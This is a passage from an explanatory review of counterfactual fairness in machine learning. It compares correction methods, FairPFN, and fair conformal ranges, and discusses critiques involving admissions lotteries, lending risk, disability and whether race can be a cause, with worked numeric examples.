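The first correction gives what the paper calls equal opportunity. The second gives what it calls affirmative action, which it treats as identical to counterfactual fairness. The paper illustrates both with a simulated admissions process that is biased against women:

| Applicant | Ordinary prediction | After correction 1 | After correction 2 |
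|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, score 85 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Man, score 85 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Woman, score 65 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The second correction moves the predictions for the first two applicants apart again, because a woman who scored 85 would have scored higher as a man.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated admissions and on public data about income, credit and recidivism. They report that it was more accurate than other methods that meet the same criterion, and that it matched past decisions more closely than FairLearning, the Level 2 algorithm from 2017. They knew the true causal model only for the simulated data. Matching past decisions is also a questionable measure of success when those decisions were unfair.

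### Combining the two records

*Counterfactually Fair Representation* (Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, 2023) changes the model's inputs instead of its output. (Zhiqun Zuo is a different researcher from the Zuo who studied partially known causal graphs.) For each person, the algorithm draws a value of U, generates the counterfactual features, and combines them with the actual features using a symmetric function, which ignores the order of its inputs. An ordinary model then learns from the combined features and U.

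The applicant has an actual score of 0.5 and a counterfactual score of 1.0, which average 0.75. If A had been 0, the two scores would have been swapped and the average would still have been 0.75. U would also have been the same, so any model trained on the average and U is counterfactually fair.

Zuo and colleagues present this as a way to use features that the 2017 method discards, but only Level 1 discards them. Levels 2 and 3 use them to infer U. In a deterministic model, U determines both the actual and the counterfactual score, so their average contains no information that U lacks. The average can still help a simple model by putting that information in a form that is easier to use.

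The researchers used the law school data and the Adult census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex was the protected attribute in both. They did not know the true causal model, so they learned two versions of it with variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress records into latent variables and then reconstruct them. Their 2017-style baseline predicts from the latent variables and the features that sex does not affect, so it corresponds to Level 2.

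The last column below divides the average change in the new method's predictions when sex changes by the same figure for the unconstrained model.

| Test | Unconstrained | Level 2 baseline | Symmetric features | Unfairness remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, model 1 (accuracy) | 81.4% | 76.0% | 79.5% | 5% |
| Adult, model 2 (accuracy) | 81.7% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 7% |
| Law school, model 1 (MSE) | 0.866 | 0.890 | 0.869 | 49% |
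| Law school, model 2 (MSE) | 0.868 | 0.878 | 0.869 | 80% |

On the law school data, the method recovered about 90% of the accuracy that the baseline had lost, but it also left between half and four-fifths of the unfairness. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from information that the criterion forbids. The results on the Adult data are more convincing, because little unfairness remained.

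According to the theorem, the new method is perfectly fair, so these percentages should be zero. They are probably higher because the autoencoder does not recover exactly the same U and the same pair of records when it starts from the counterfactual record. With model 2 on the law school data, an older method that only penalises changes in the prediction was slightly fairer than the new one (an average change of 0.099 against 0.108) and almost as accurate.

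Zuo and colleagues also tried relaxing the criterion, which is the only way to reduce the loss it makes unavoidable. In one case they treated the effect of sex on education as acceptable, and in the other its effect on the type of employer. With model 1 on Adult, accuracy stayed at 79.5% in both cases, so the relaxation gained almost nothing.

### Averaging the two predictions

The plug-in method of Zhou and colleagues is simpler than either earlier method. It runs an ordinary predictor on a person's actual and counterfactual records and averages the two predictions, weighting each by the share of the population with that record's value of A.

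In the example at the start of this section, the best unconstrained predictor is X + 0.1A, and a quarter of applicants have A = 1. The applicant's prediction takes three steps:

1. For the actual record (A = 1, X = 0.5), the ordinary prediction is 0.6.
2. For the counterfactual record (A = 0, X = 1.0), it is 1.0.
3. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.90.

Starting from the counterfactual record gives the same two predictions and the same weights, so the answer is again 0.90. The unweighted average, 0.80, would also be fair, but it would add 0.04 to the MSE instead of 0.03 because it gives the smaller group too much weight.

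Theorem 3.3 of the paper states that no counterfactually fair predictor has a lower expected error than this weighted average. The proof considers all people with the same U. A fair predictor must give them a single number, and under squared error the best single number is their average outcome. The same holds for cross-entropy. The theorem has four conditions:

- A and U are independent.
- Within each group, every set of features corresponds to exactly one value of U, so each person has a single counterfactual record.
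- The counterfactual records are correct.
- The ordinary predictor is the best possible one.

The last condition is not necessary for fairness, because the averaging makes even a poor predictor counterfactually fair as long as the counterfactual records are correct.

The 2019 correction by Wang and colleagues also gives 0.90 here, because the relationships are linear. If the ordinary predictor instead counts scores double for people with A = 1, the plug-in average is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.00, while the 2019 correction gives 1.09. The results differ because the correction's first step pairs a score of 0.5 with A = 0, which describes someone with a different U. Zhou and colleagues say that the optimality result in a 2023 version of Wang's work assumes that A is independent of the other features. If it were, the scores would contain no penalty to correct.

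An ideal model trained on U alone would predict the average outcome of people with the same U. Under the theorem's conditions, a Level 3 predictor with enough data and a flexible enough model would therefore also give the applicant 0.90. Any advantage of the plug-in method over such a predictor must come from how well each learns from limited data.

Zhou and colleagues compared their plug-in method with a predictor that uses only U and with the 2023 method, on four simulated tasks where they knew the true causal model. All three methods were perfectly fair, and the plug-in method had the lowest error. This could be because the effect of A on the outcome acts as noise for a model trained on U alone, while the ordinary predictor used in the plug-in method learns that effect separately.

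They then simulated law school records from a model fitted to the real ones, with sex as the protected attribute. They used the true counterfactuals only to score the predictors. An improved plug-in method was both fairer and more accurate than the other two. It adds each person's estimated counterfactual record to the training data, labelled with the person's real outcome. The paper shows these results only as plots without error bars.

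Errors in the counterfactuals carry over into the predictions. If the estimated features are off by at most ε, and a one-unit change in the features changes the ordinary prediction by at most L, the average unfairness is at most Lε. Suppose the school believes that A lowers scores by 0.3 when it actually lowers them by 0.5. The school predicts 0.75 for the applicant, but would have predicted 0.95 had A been 0. The difference of 0.2 equals the limit Lε, since L = 1 and ε = 0.2.

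### A direct comparison from 2026

A newer study by Guldogan and colleagues largely supersedes the separate tests from 2019 to 2024, because it runs the main methods on the same data and reports exact figures. All the methods use linear models. The baseline trained only on latent variables corresponds to Level 3, since the causal models are deterministic. The researchers knew the true causal model for the synthetic data, but for the law school data, where race was the protected attribute, they fitted a linear causal model and treated it as true.

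The last column gives the average change in a student's prediction when race changes, after the researchers added random errors to the latent variables.

| Predictor | MSE, synthetic data | MSE, law school | Unfairness with errors, law school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.377 | 0.758 | 0.723 |
| Latent variables only (Level 3) | 1.112 | 0.829 | 0.087 |
| Symmetric features (2023) | 0.832 | 0.827 | 0.045 |
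| Plug-in average (2024) | 0.826 | 0.828 | 0.056 |

On the synthetic data, the later methods look far better than Level 3. The equations that generated the data imply that no fair predictor can get an MSE below about 0.81, since noise contributes 0.36 and the formula for the unavoidable loss gives another 0.45. The 2023 and 2024 methods nearly reach this limit. The Level 3 baseline is 0.30 above it because the features depend on the latent variables through sines and cosines, which a linear model cannot fit. A more flexible model trained on the same latent variables could have closed the gap.

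On the law school data, the three fair methods perform about equally well. Their results differ by 0.002, which is less than the variation of about 0.007 between random splits of the data. When all the relationships are linear, each method is a weighted sum of the same residuals, so there is no lost accuracy for the later methods to recover.

Their shared loss of about 0.07 seems to come almost entirely from the criterion. About 84% of the students are white, so the variance of the race indicator A is about 0.135. Changing race changes the unconstrained prediction by 0.723, and 0.135 × 0.723² ≈ 0.07. RMSE rises from 0.871 to 0.910, an increase close to the gap between the Full model and Fair Add in the original study.

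When the latent variables contained errors, the later methods were about half as unfair as the Level 3 baseline, probably because they also use the student's real record, which has no added error. Their MSEs hardly changed.

The researchers also predicted people's professions from 393,423 short biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 80.1% to 79.9% with symmetric features and to 79.5% with the plug-in average. The plug-in method was less accurate than symmetric features even though a theorem proves it optimal, but that theorem assumes correct counterfactuals and a perfect ordinary predictor. There was no Level 3 baseline because the latent variables behind the text were unknown.

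### Fair ranges instead of single predictions

Guldogan and colleagues mainly aimed to extend counterfactual fairness to conformal prediction, which gives a range of likely outcomes instead of a single number. The standard method tests a predictor on a separate group of people and finds the error size that its predictions do not exceed for 90% of them. If that error is 1.4, a student with a prediction of 0.6 gets a range from −0.8 to 2.0. If new students come from the same population, their outcomes will fall within their ranges at least 90% of the time.

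These ranges are unfair if the predictions are. The fair version scores each possible outcome by its average distance from the actual and counterfactual predictions. With predictions of 0.6 and 1.0, an outcome of 0.9 has distances of 0.3 and 0.1, so its score is 0.2. The range includes every outcome that scores below a cut-off, which the researchers set in the usual way. Swapping the two predictions doesn't change any score, so the range is counterfactually fair.

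This method requires no retraining, and the range is fair even when the underlying predictor is not. But the unfair single prediction still exists, and the range offers no protection if a school looks at that prediction.

The fair ranges for the law school data were 3.11 grade points wide on average, compared with 2.85 for the standard method and about 2.96 for ranges built around the three fair predictors. None of these is very informative, because a single 90% range used for every student would be about 3.1 points wide if grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.95.

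### Can a model do without the user's causal assumptions?

All of these methods need a causal model to produce counterfactual records. *FairPFN* (2025) introduces a transformer that does not require the user to supply a causal model. Transformers are the type of neural network behind large language models, but this one works on tables of data.

Its designers trained it on about 1.5 million synthetic causal models. For each one, they generated a biased data set in which a two-valued protected attribute affected the other variables. They then removed the attribute's outgoing arrows and generated the outcomes again. The network learned to predict these new outcomes from the biased data. To use it on new data, a user only has to say which column is the protected attribute.

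The main 2017-style baseline pools the three levels, using whichever unaffected features, latent variables and residuals are available. In a comparison on 600 simulated data sets, this baseline had the true values of all of these, while FairPFN had only the observed data. In 40% of the data sets, every method that was fairer than FairPFN was also less accurate. Another baseline, which averaged the predictions for the actual and counterfactual records much like the plug-in method, had a lower error than the pooled baseline.

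The designers also tested FairPFN on the law school and Adult data, with race as the protected attribute. They did not know the true causal models, so they estimated the residuals for the baseline and the counterfactuals for the fairness test. FairPFN was about as accurate as the unconstrained model, and the average effect of race on its predictions was below 0.01 in both data sets. The designers report that the largest change in an individual's prediction was less than 0.05 for the law school data. For Adult, they give conflicting figures of less than 0.2 in the main text and 0.75 in an appendix caption.

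FairPFN handles only yes-or-no outcomes, and its corrections are less reliable with fewer than about 250 records. It behaves like an ordinary classifier if the protected attribute has causes of its own or there are several protected attributes. In the law school test, removing the effect of race made the predictions more strongly related to sex.

Different causal models can fit the same data, and FairPFN cannot avoid this problem. It effectively averages over the models that resemble its training examples, so it relies on the examples its designers chose instead of a causal model the user chose. This helps users without causal expertise, but it makes the assumptions harder to inspect.

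### What if luck differs between the two cases?

The plug-in method needs one definite counterfactual record for each person, which Level 2 does not provide. A predictor based only on ability avoids the problem but discards everything else in the record.

The regression method of Generali Lince and colleagues keeps some of that information. It adjusts the output of an existing predictor in three steps:

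1. Compare the student with others in the same group who have the same ability, and find the percentile of the student's prediction.
2. Find the prediction at that percentile among equally able students in every group.
3. Average these predictions, weighted by the size of each group.

Suppose a student is at the 80th percentile, where the prediction is 0.6 in the student's own group and 1.0 in the other. If the student's group makes up a quarter of the population, the fair prediction is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.90. This method takes the same average as the plug-in method but pairs predictions by percentile. It resembles within-group rescaling, except that it compares only students of equal ability.

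Two equally able students can now receive different predictions, as long as the predictions have the same distribution in each group. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that this is the most accurate predictor that meets their version of the criterion, which draws new luck for every counterfactual record. Someone who thinks a student's luck should stay the same could still find the predictor unfair, because the student's actual and counterfactual records may fall at different percentiles.

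Ability is continuous, so the method has to group students into bands. The bands must be narrow enough that students in each have similar ability, but wide enough to hold the students needed to estimate percentiles well. With the best band width, the guaranteed limits on unfairness and extra error both shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of records, so halving them takes about eight times as much data.

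The researchers knew the true causal model in their simulations but not for the law school data, where they took the latent variable from Level 2. The guarantees assume that the formula for ability is known, so they do not cover mistakes in it.

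## Does a counterfactually fair prediction lead to a fair decision?

A law school that predicts grades must still decide whom to admit to a limited number of places. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, applied counterfactual fairness to the admission decision itself. They proved that requiring it usually leaves a college with a worse policy by the college's own standards. In their main example, the college must admit students by lottery.

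### Why fair admissions can become a lottery

In their setup, a college sees each applicant's race and test score and chooses a probability of admission for each combination. The value of admitting an applicant is the chance that they will graduate, plus a bonus λ if they belong to an underrepresented group. Officials may disagree about the size of λ, but it can't be negative. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy that fits the same number of places is better for every value of λ.

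Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that counterfactually fair policies are strongly Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but they are so rare that someone who picked a distribution at random would have no chance of hitting one. The theorem also has conditions:

- The officials agree on how to rank applicants within each group, and on which applicants are worth admitting at all.
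- The value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly, without large groups of ties.
- An applicant's actual value to the college does not determine what it would have been in the other group.

They illustrated the result with 100,000 simulated applicants, a third of them from the underrepresented group (A = 1), and places for half. The equations are

E = 1 − A + noise

M = E + noise

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E × M + 7 × noise

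where E is educational opportunity, M is academic preparation and T is the test score. Better-prepared students are more likely to graduate. The best counterfactually fair policy gives every applicant a 50% chance of admission, whatever their score. Other policies would have produced more graduates and a more diverse class.

An example with only two scores, high and low, shows why the result is a lottery. Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission, 90%, are those with A = 1 and a high score. If they had A = 0 instead, 95% of them would have scored high and 5% low. Fairness requires their average chance to be 90% then too. Since nobody's chance is above 90%, the average can only be 90% if high and low scorers with A = 0 both have a 90% chance. Low scorers with A = 1 would therefore have had a 90% chance with A = 0, so fairness requires that they have it now as well.

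If the college also knew the applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, a fair policy could use age to decide whom to admit, but still not test scores. Level 1 imposes the same restriction.

The lottery disappears if race changes everyone's score by the same amount. In the equations above, changing A from 1 to 0 raises E and M by one each, which raises the score by 9 + E + M points. The increase differs between applicants only because of the product E × M. Without that product, the increase would be 8 points for everyone, and the college could set the cut-off 8 points lower for the underrepresented group.

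Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant effects to be rare, because race probably affects test scores in complex ways. That seems right, but the lottery also depends on requiring exact fairness. With a cut-off shifted by about 9 points, most of the simulated applicants would still get the same decision in both cases.

Neither result covers a Level 3 model with a single score, because the actual score then determines the counterfactual one. For example, if the applicant's equation is X = −0.5A + U and the expected outcome is U − 0.4A, as in the earlier example about accuracy, the best prediction is X + 0.1A. A school that adds a diversity bonus of 0.4 would rank applicants by X + 0.5A, which is exactly the counterfactually fair ranking. That policy can't be dominated, because at least one school would choose it freely. This argument relies on Level 3's strong assumption that a person's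 error would be the same in the actual and counterfactual cases.

### Predictions and decisions

Silva answers the same kind of objection in his 2024 note, though he does not discuss this theorem. In his view, counterfactual fairness filters the information that a prediction may use, and decisions are a separate step. A school can predict each applicant's first-year average separately, but it then has to allocate places, and offering a place to one applicant may mean rejecting another. Silva would let the school use a fixed rule for this, which might include a minimum intake of students from a particular background. He writes that anyone who expects the criterion alone to settle such questions has "seriously misunderstood it".

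The original paper helped cause the confusion. Its abstract calls a *decision* fair if it is the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds, and Silva admits that he and his co-authors used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably there. Some researchers still apply the criterion to decisions. For example, *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an admissions example in which each female applicant must have the same probability of admission as if she had been male.

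Silva's distinction answers the theorem, because a college that may adjust its decisions after the prediction step no longer has to use a dominated policy. But it also weakens the criterion's protection for applicants, who presumably care more about getting in than about their predicted grades. If a college admits everyone whose fair prediction is above a fixed cut-off, its decisions are counterfactually fair too. Once it reserves places for a protected group, changing an applicant's group can change the decision.

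Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend that the college instead choose the policy with the best expected consequences and state openly how much it values diversity. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) make the same recommendation for algorithms in general. They add that their critique also applies in spirit to approximate fairness constraints.

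This approach requires the college to estimate how admission affects each applicant's chance of graduating, and its officials to agree on what they value. The efficient policies also use a separate cut-off for each group. But as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that colleges may not explicitly consider race in admissions, though they may consider an applicant's account of how race affected their life. Levels 2 and 3 could face the same legal obstacle, because they use race to interpret test scores.

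### A loan to someone whom customers avoid

A fair prediction can also understate a real risk. A reviewer of the 2017 paper asked what happens if banks lend fairly to women but customers still avoid businesses that women own. The customers' prejudice takes effect after the loan, so the bank cannot remove it by correcting the applicant's record.

Suppose a bank earns $15,000 when a business owner repays a loan and loses $80,000 when the owner defaults. Owners with a certain business plan default 10% of the time, but customers' prejudice raises the rate to 20% for a quarter of these owners. A counterfactually fair predictor must give them all the same risk, and the most accurate choice is the average, 12.5%.

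| Owner | Actual risk | Fair prediction | Bank's average result per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers are prejudiced | 20% | 12.5% | −$4,000 |
| Customers are not prejudiced | 10% | 12.5% | +$5,500 |

The bank breaks even at a risk of about 16%. It would approve everyone if it used the fair prediction, but only the second type of owner if it used the actual risk.

One reason to use the actual risk is concern for the borrower. Silva calls this a more fundamental criticism than the technical ones, and asks whether the bank is doing applicants a favour if the odds remain stacked against them. Someone whose business fails may be left with debt and may have missed a better opportunity. Similarly, a student admitted on a fair prediction may face the same obstacles during the course as before it, and might have done better in a less demanding programme. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that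 it may also sound unfair to make banks lend at rates that don't match the businesses' chances of success.

Silva replies that a higher chance of failure does not make failure certain, and that institutions could share the burden. Governments or charities could fund part of the loan, or banks could receive tax incentives. A university could make it easy for a struggling student to transfer to a programme that suits them better. He would also allow the bank to screen out extreme cases using the actual risk and then rank the remaining applicants by the fair prediction.

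In the example, a subsidy of $4,000 per loan would cover the bank's loss on the first type of owner. Without the subsidy, profits from the other owners cover that loss, and the bank still earns an average of $3,125 per loan. But a competitor that used actual risks could offer those other owners better terms and leave the first bank with the loans that lose money. Silva's proposal therefore works best with public money or a rule that binds every lender. Borrowers should still see their actual risk, because a fair prediction of 12.5% is a poor guide to whether they should take on debt.

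Kusner and colleagues hope that fair lending would also reduce the prejudice over time, because more women would run successful businesses and this might change how customers behave. They suggest using causal models to estimate such long-run effects but offer no estimate.

### An exceptional applicant whom the model treats as average

Fawkes and colleagues describe a law school applicant with a severe disability that, on average, halves the time a person can study. Someone who finished college, took the entrance exam and did well enough to apply despite this is probably exceptional, and would probably have outperformed most other applicants without the disability. But the usual kind of causal model assumes that applicants with the disability would, without it, have looked like the other applicants. A predictor that is fair under that model therefore treats this person as average.

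Silva says the example puzzles him, because a counterfactually fair predictor is one way to avoid this. He builds the prediction from two scores for each person, the ones they would get with and without the disability, and gives both a positive weight. He also assumes that the disability never raises anyone's score.

Suppose two applicants both score 70, only the first has the disability, and its true effect is to lower scores by 10 points. The prediction below is the average of the two scores.

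| Applicant | Assumed effect | Score with the disability | Score without it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disability | −10 | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Does not have it | −10 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Has the disability | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Does not have it | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If the effect of the disability is estimated correctly, the predictor accounts for the first applicant's achievement, as Silva argues. But Fawkes and colleagues' example concerns how a school would estimate that effect. If only exceptional people with the disability apply, the two groups of applicants may have the same average score. A school that fitted a model to those applicants would then estimate no effect, as in the last two rows, and Silva's predictor would give the two people the same prediction. His inequality would still hold, but only as a tie. Silva is therefore right about the definition, but this doesn't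 refute Fawkes and colleagues' point about what a school would get from its data, which is also correct. Silva agrees with them that selection bias is a serious problem.

### When some effects are acceptable

Some effects of a protected attribute may be fair. In the Berkeley admissions example, Kusner and colleagues judge the gap between men and women acceptable if the choice of course was under the applicant's control. The ordinary definition of counterfactual fairness does not allow this exception.

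Path-specific fairness, which Kusner and colleagues call path-dependent, does allow it. The modeller draws the causal graph and marks the paths from A to the outcome that count as unfair. The test then changes A along only those paths and keeps the other features at their actual values.

Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. A woman applied to the second. If she had been a man, there is a 50% chance she would have applied to the first.

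- **Ordinary counterfactual fairness.** Her chance of admission is 20%, but as a man it would have been 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. The decision is unfair.
- **Path-specific fairness, with course choice acceptable.** Her choice of department stays the same, so her chance is 20% in both cases and the decision is fair. If the department admitted 25% of its male applicants, the five-point difference would still count as unfair.

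Silva describes how to build such a predictor. Suppose sex affects both the choice of course and an interviewer's rating, and the course also affects the rating. If only the direct effect of sex on the rating is unfair, the predictor may use the actual course, but it has to replace the actual rating with two others: the rating the person would have received as a man who applied to that course, and the rating they would have received as a woman who did. Silva warns that this is much easier to describe than to do, because one of the two ratings is always unobserved.

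Deciding which paths are acceptable is a moral judgement. Kusner and colleagues write that free will overrides any cultural conditions behind the women's choice of course. Someone who thinks schools steered girls away from the less competitive subjects could mark that path as unfair.

Path-specific fairness also leads to the lottery. In the simulation by Nilforoshan and colleagues, a college might accept the effect of race on preparation but object to its effect on scores through access to test coaching. Changing A along the coaching path raises the score by 4 + M points, which again differs between applicants, so the college still has to admit everyone with the same probability.

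### Can race or sex be a cause?

All of these tests suppose that a person's race or sex could have been different. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that this makes sense. They ask what it would mean for Nora, a Latina applicant, to be the same person without being Latina, and they argue that the answer depends on what race is. They consider three views:

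- **Race is biological.** It consists of inherited traits such as skin colour. A modeller can imagine changing these traits, but the view is scientifically outdated.
- **Races do not exist.** There is then nothing to change.
- **Race is socially constructed.** History and power relations created racial categories, and the concept is useful for fighting injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that a modeller can vary race apart from that purpose.

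They conclude that counterfactual fairness may need the first view, which could reinforce the associations that counterfactual fairness is supposed to remove. They also object that there are many possible worlds in which Nora is not Latina, and no neutral way to say which is most like ours. They want designers who plan to use counterfactuals to first answer ten groups of questions, such as whom they consulted about the meaning of race and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

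Part of their argument depends on misreading the criterion. They say it holds everything about a person fixed except race, but it holds fixed only what race does not affect. Someone who thinks that race is socially constructed can still say that being treated as Latina affected Nora's schooling and include that effect in the model. The modeller still faces the harder problem of deciding which parts of Nora's life belong to her race and which are effects of it.

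Kusner and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2017, calling it counterproductive to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. In their view, changing A is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. For example, researchers have changed the race that an employer perceives by randomising the names on job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people do not agree on how to perceive race either, so the modeller still has to say what the category is.

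Silva is less patient with the objection, which he calls "an old favorite zombie". He thinks some aspects of race could still be causes even if it's unclear how anyone could change every aspect at once.

The experiments with names are good evidence that perceived race can affect a decision, and they are useful for auditing an employer. They offer less support for the law school models, which depend on how race affects grades and test scores over years of schooling. Changing the name on an application doesn't capture that effect. Levels 2 and 3 therefore depend on the broader and more disputed idea of the life a person would have had if they had been of another race.

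### Keeping the attribute and changing the circumstances

In 2024, Bynum and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this problem. They keep the protected attribute as it is and ask what else would have had to be different for the person to get another outcome. This method, called a backtracking counterfactual, leaves every causal equation unchanged and varies the unobserved starting conditions, so nobody has to imagine a person with a different race.

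In their example, an employer hires everyone in the majority group and only the qualified people in the minority group. Qualifications follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a person is qualified if their value is above 0. The analysis has three steps:

1. Decide what a person could change. Here that is qualifications but not group membership.
2. Vary the qualifications and keep the cases in which the person gets the job.
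3. Compare those cases between groups.

The groups have unequal opportunities because a minority applicant gets the job only when qualified, while a majority applicant always gets it, despite being qualified in only half of the cases. Bynum and colleagues also measure the effort a person would need to get the job. With qualifications of −1.5, a minority applicant would have to improve by at least 1.5, while a majority applicant would not have to improve at all.

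This method tests for something different from counterfactual fairness, and it requires its own value judgements. Suppose the employer hired only qualified people from both groups, but poorer schools had lowered the minority's qualifications by half a point. Minority applicants would then need better luck or more ability to reach the qualifications required of both groups. Whether the method detects this depends on whether the modeller measures opportunity by the qualifications or by the circumstances behind them. Bynum and colleagues ask in a footnote whether the qualifications also reflect unequal access to resources.
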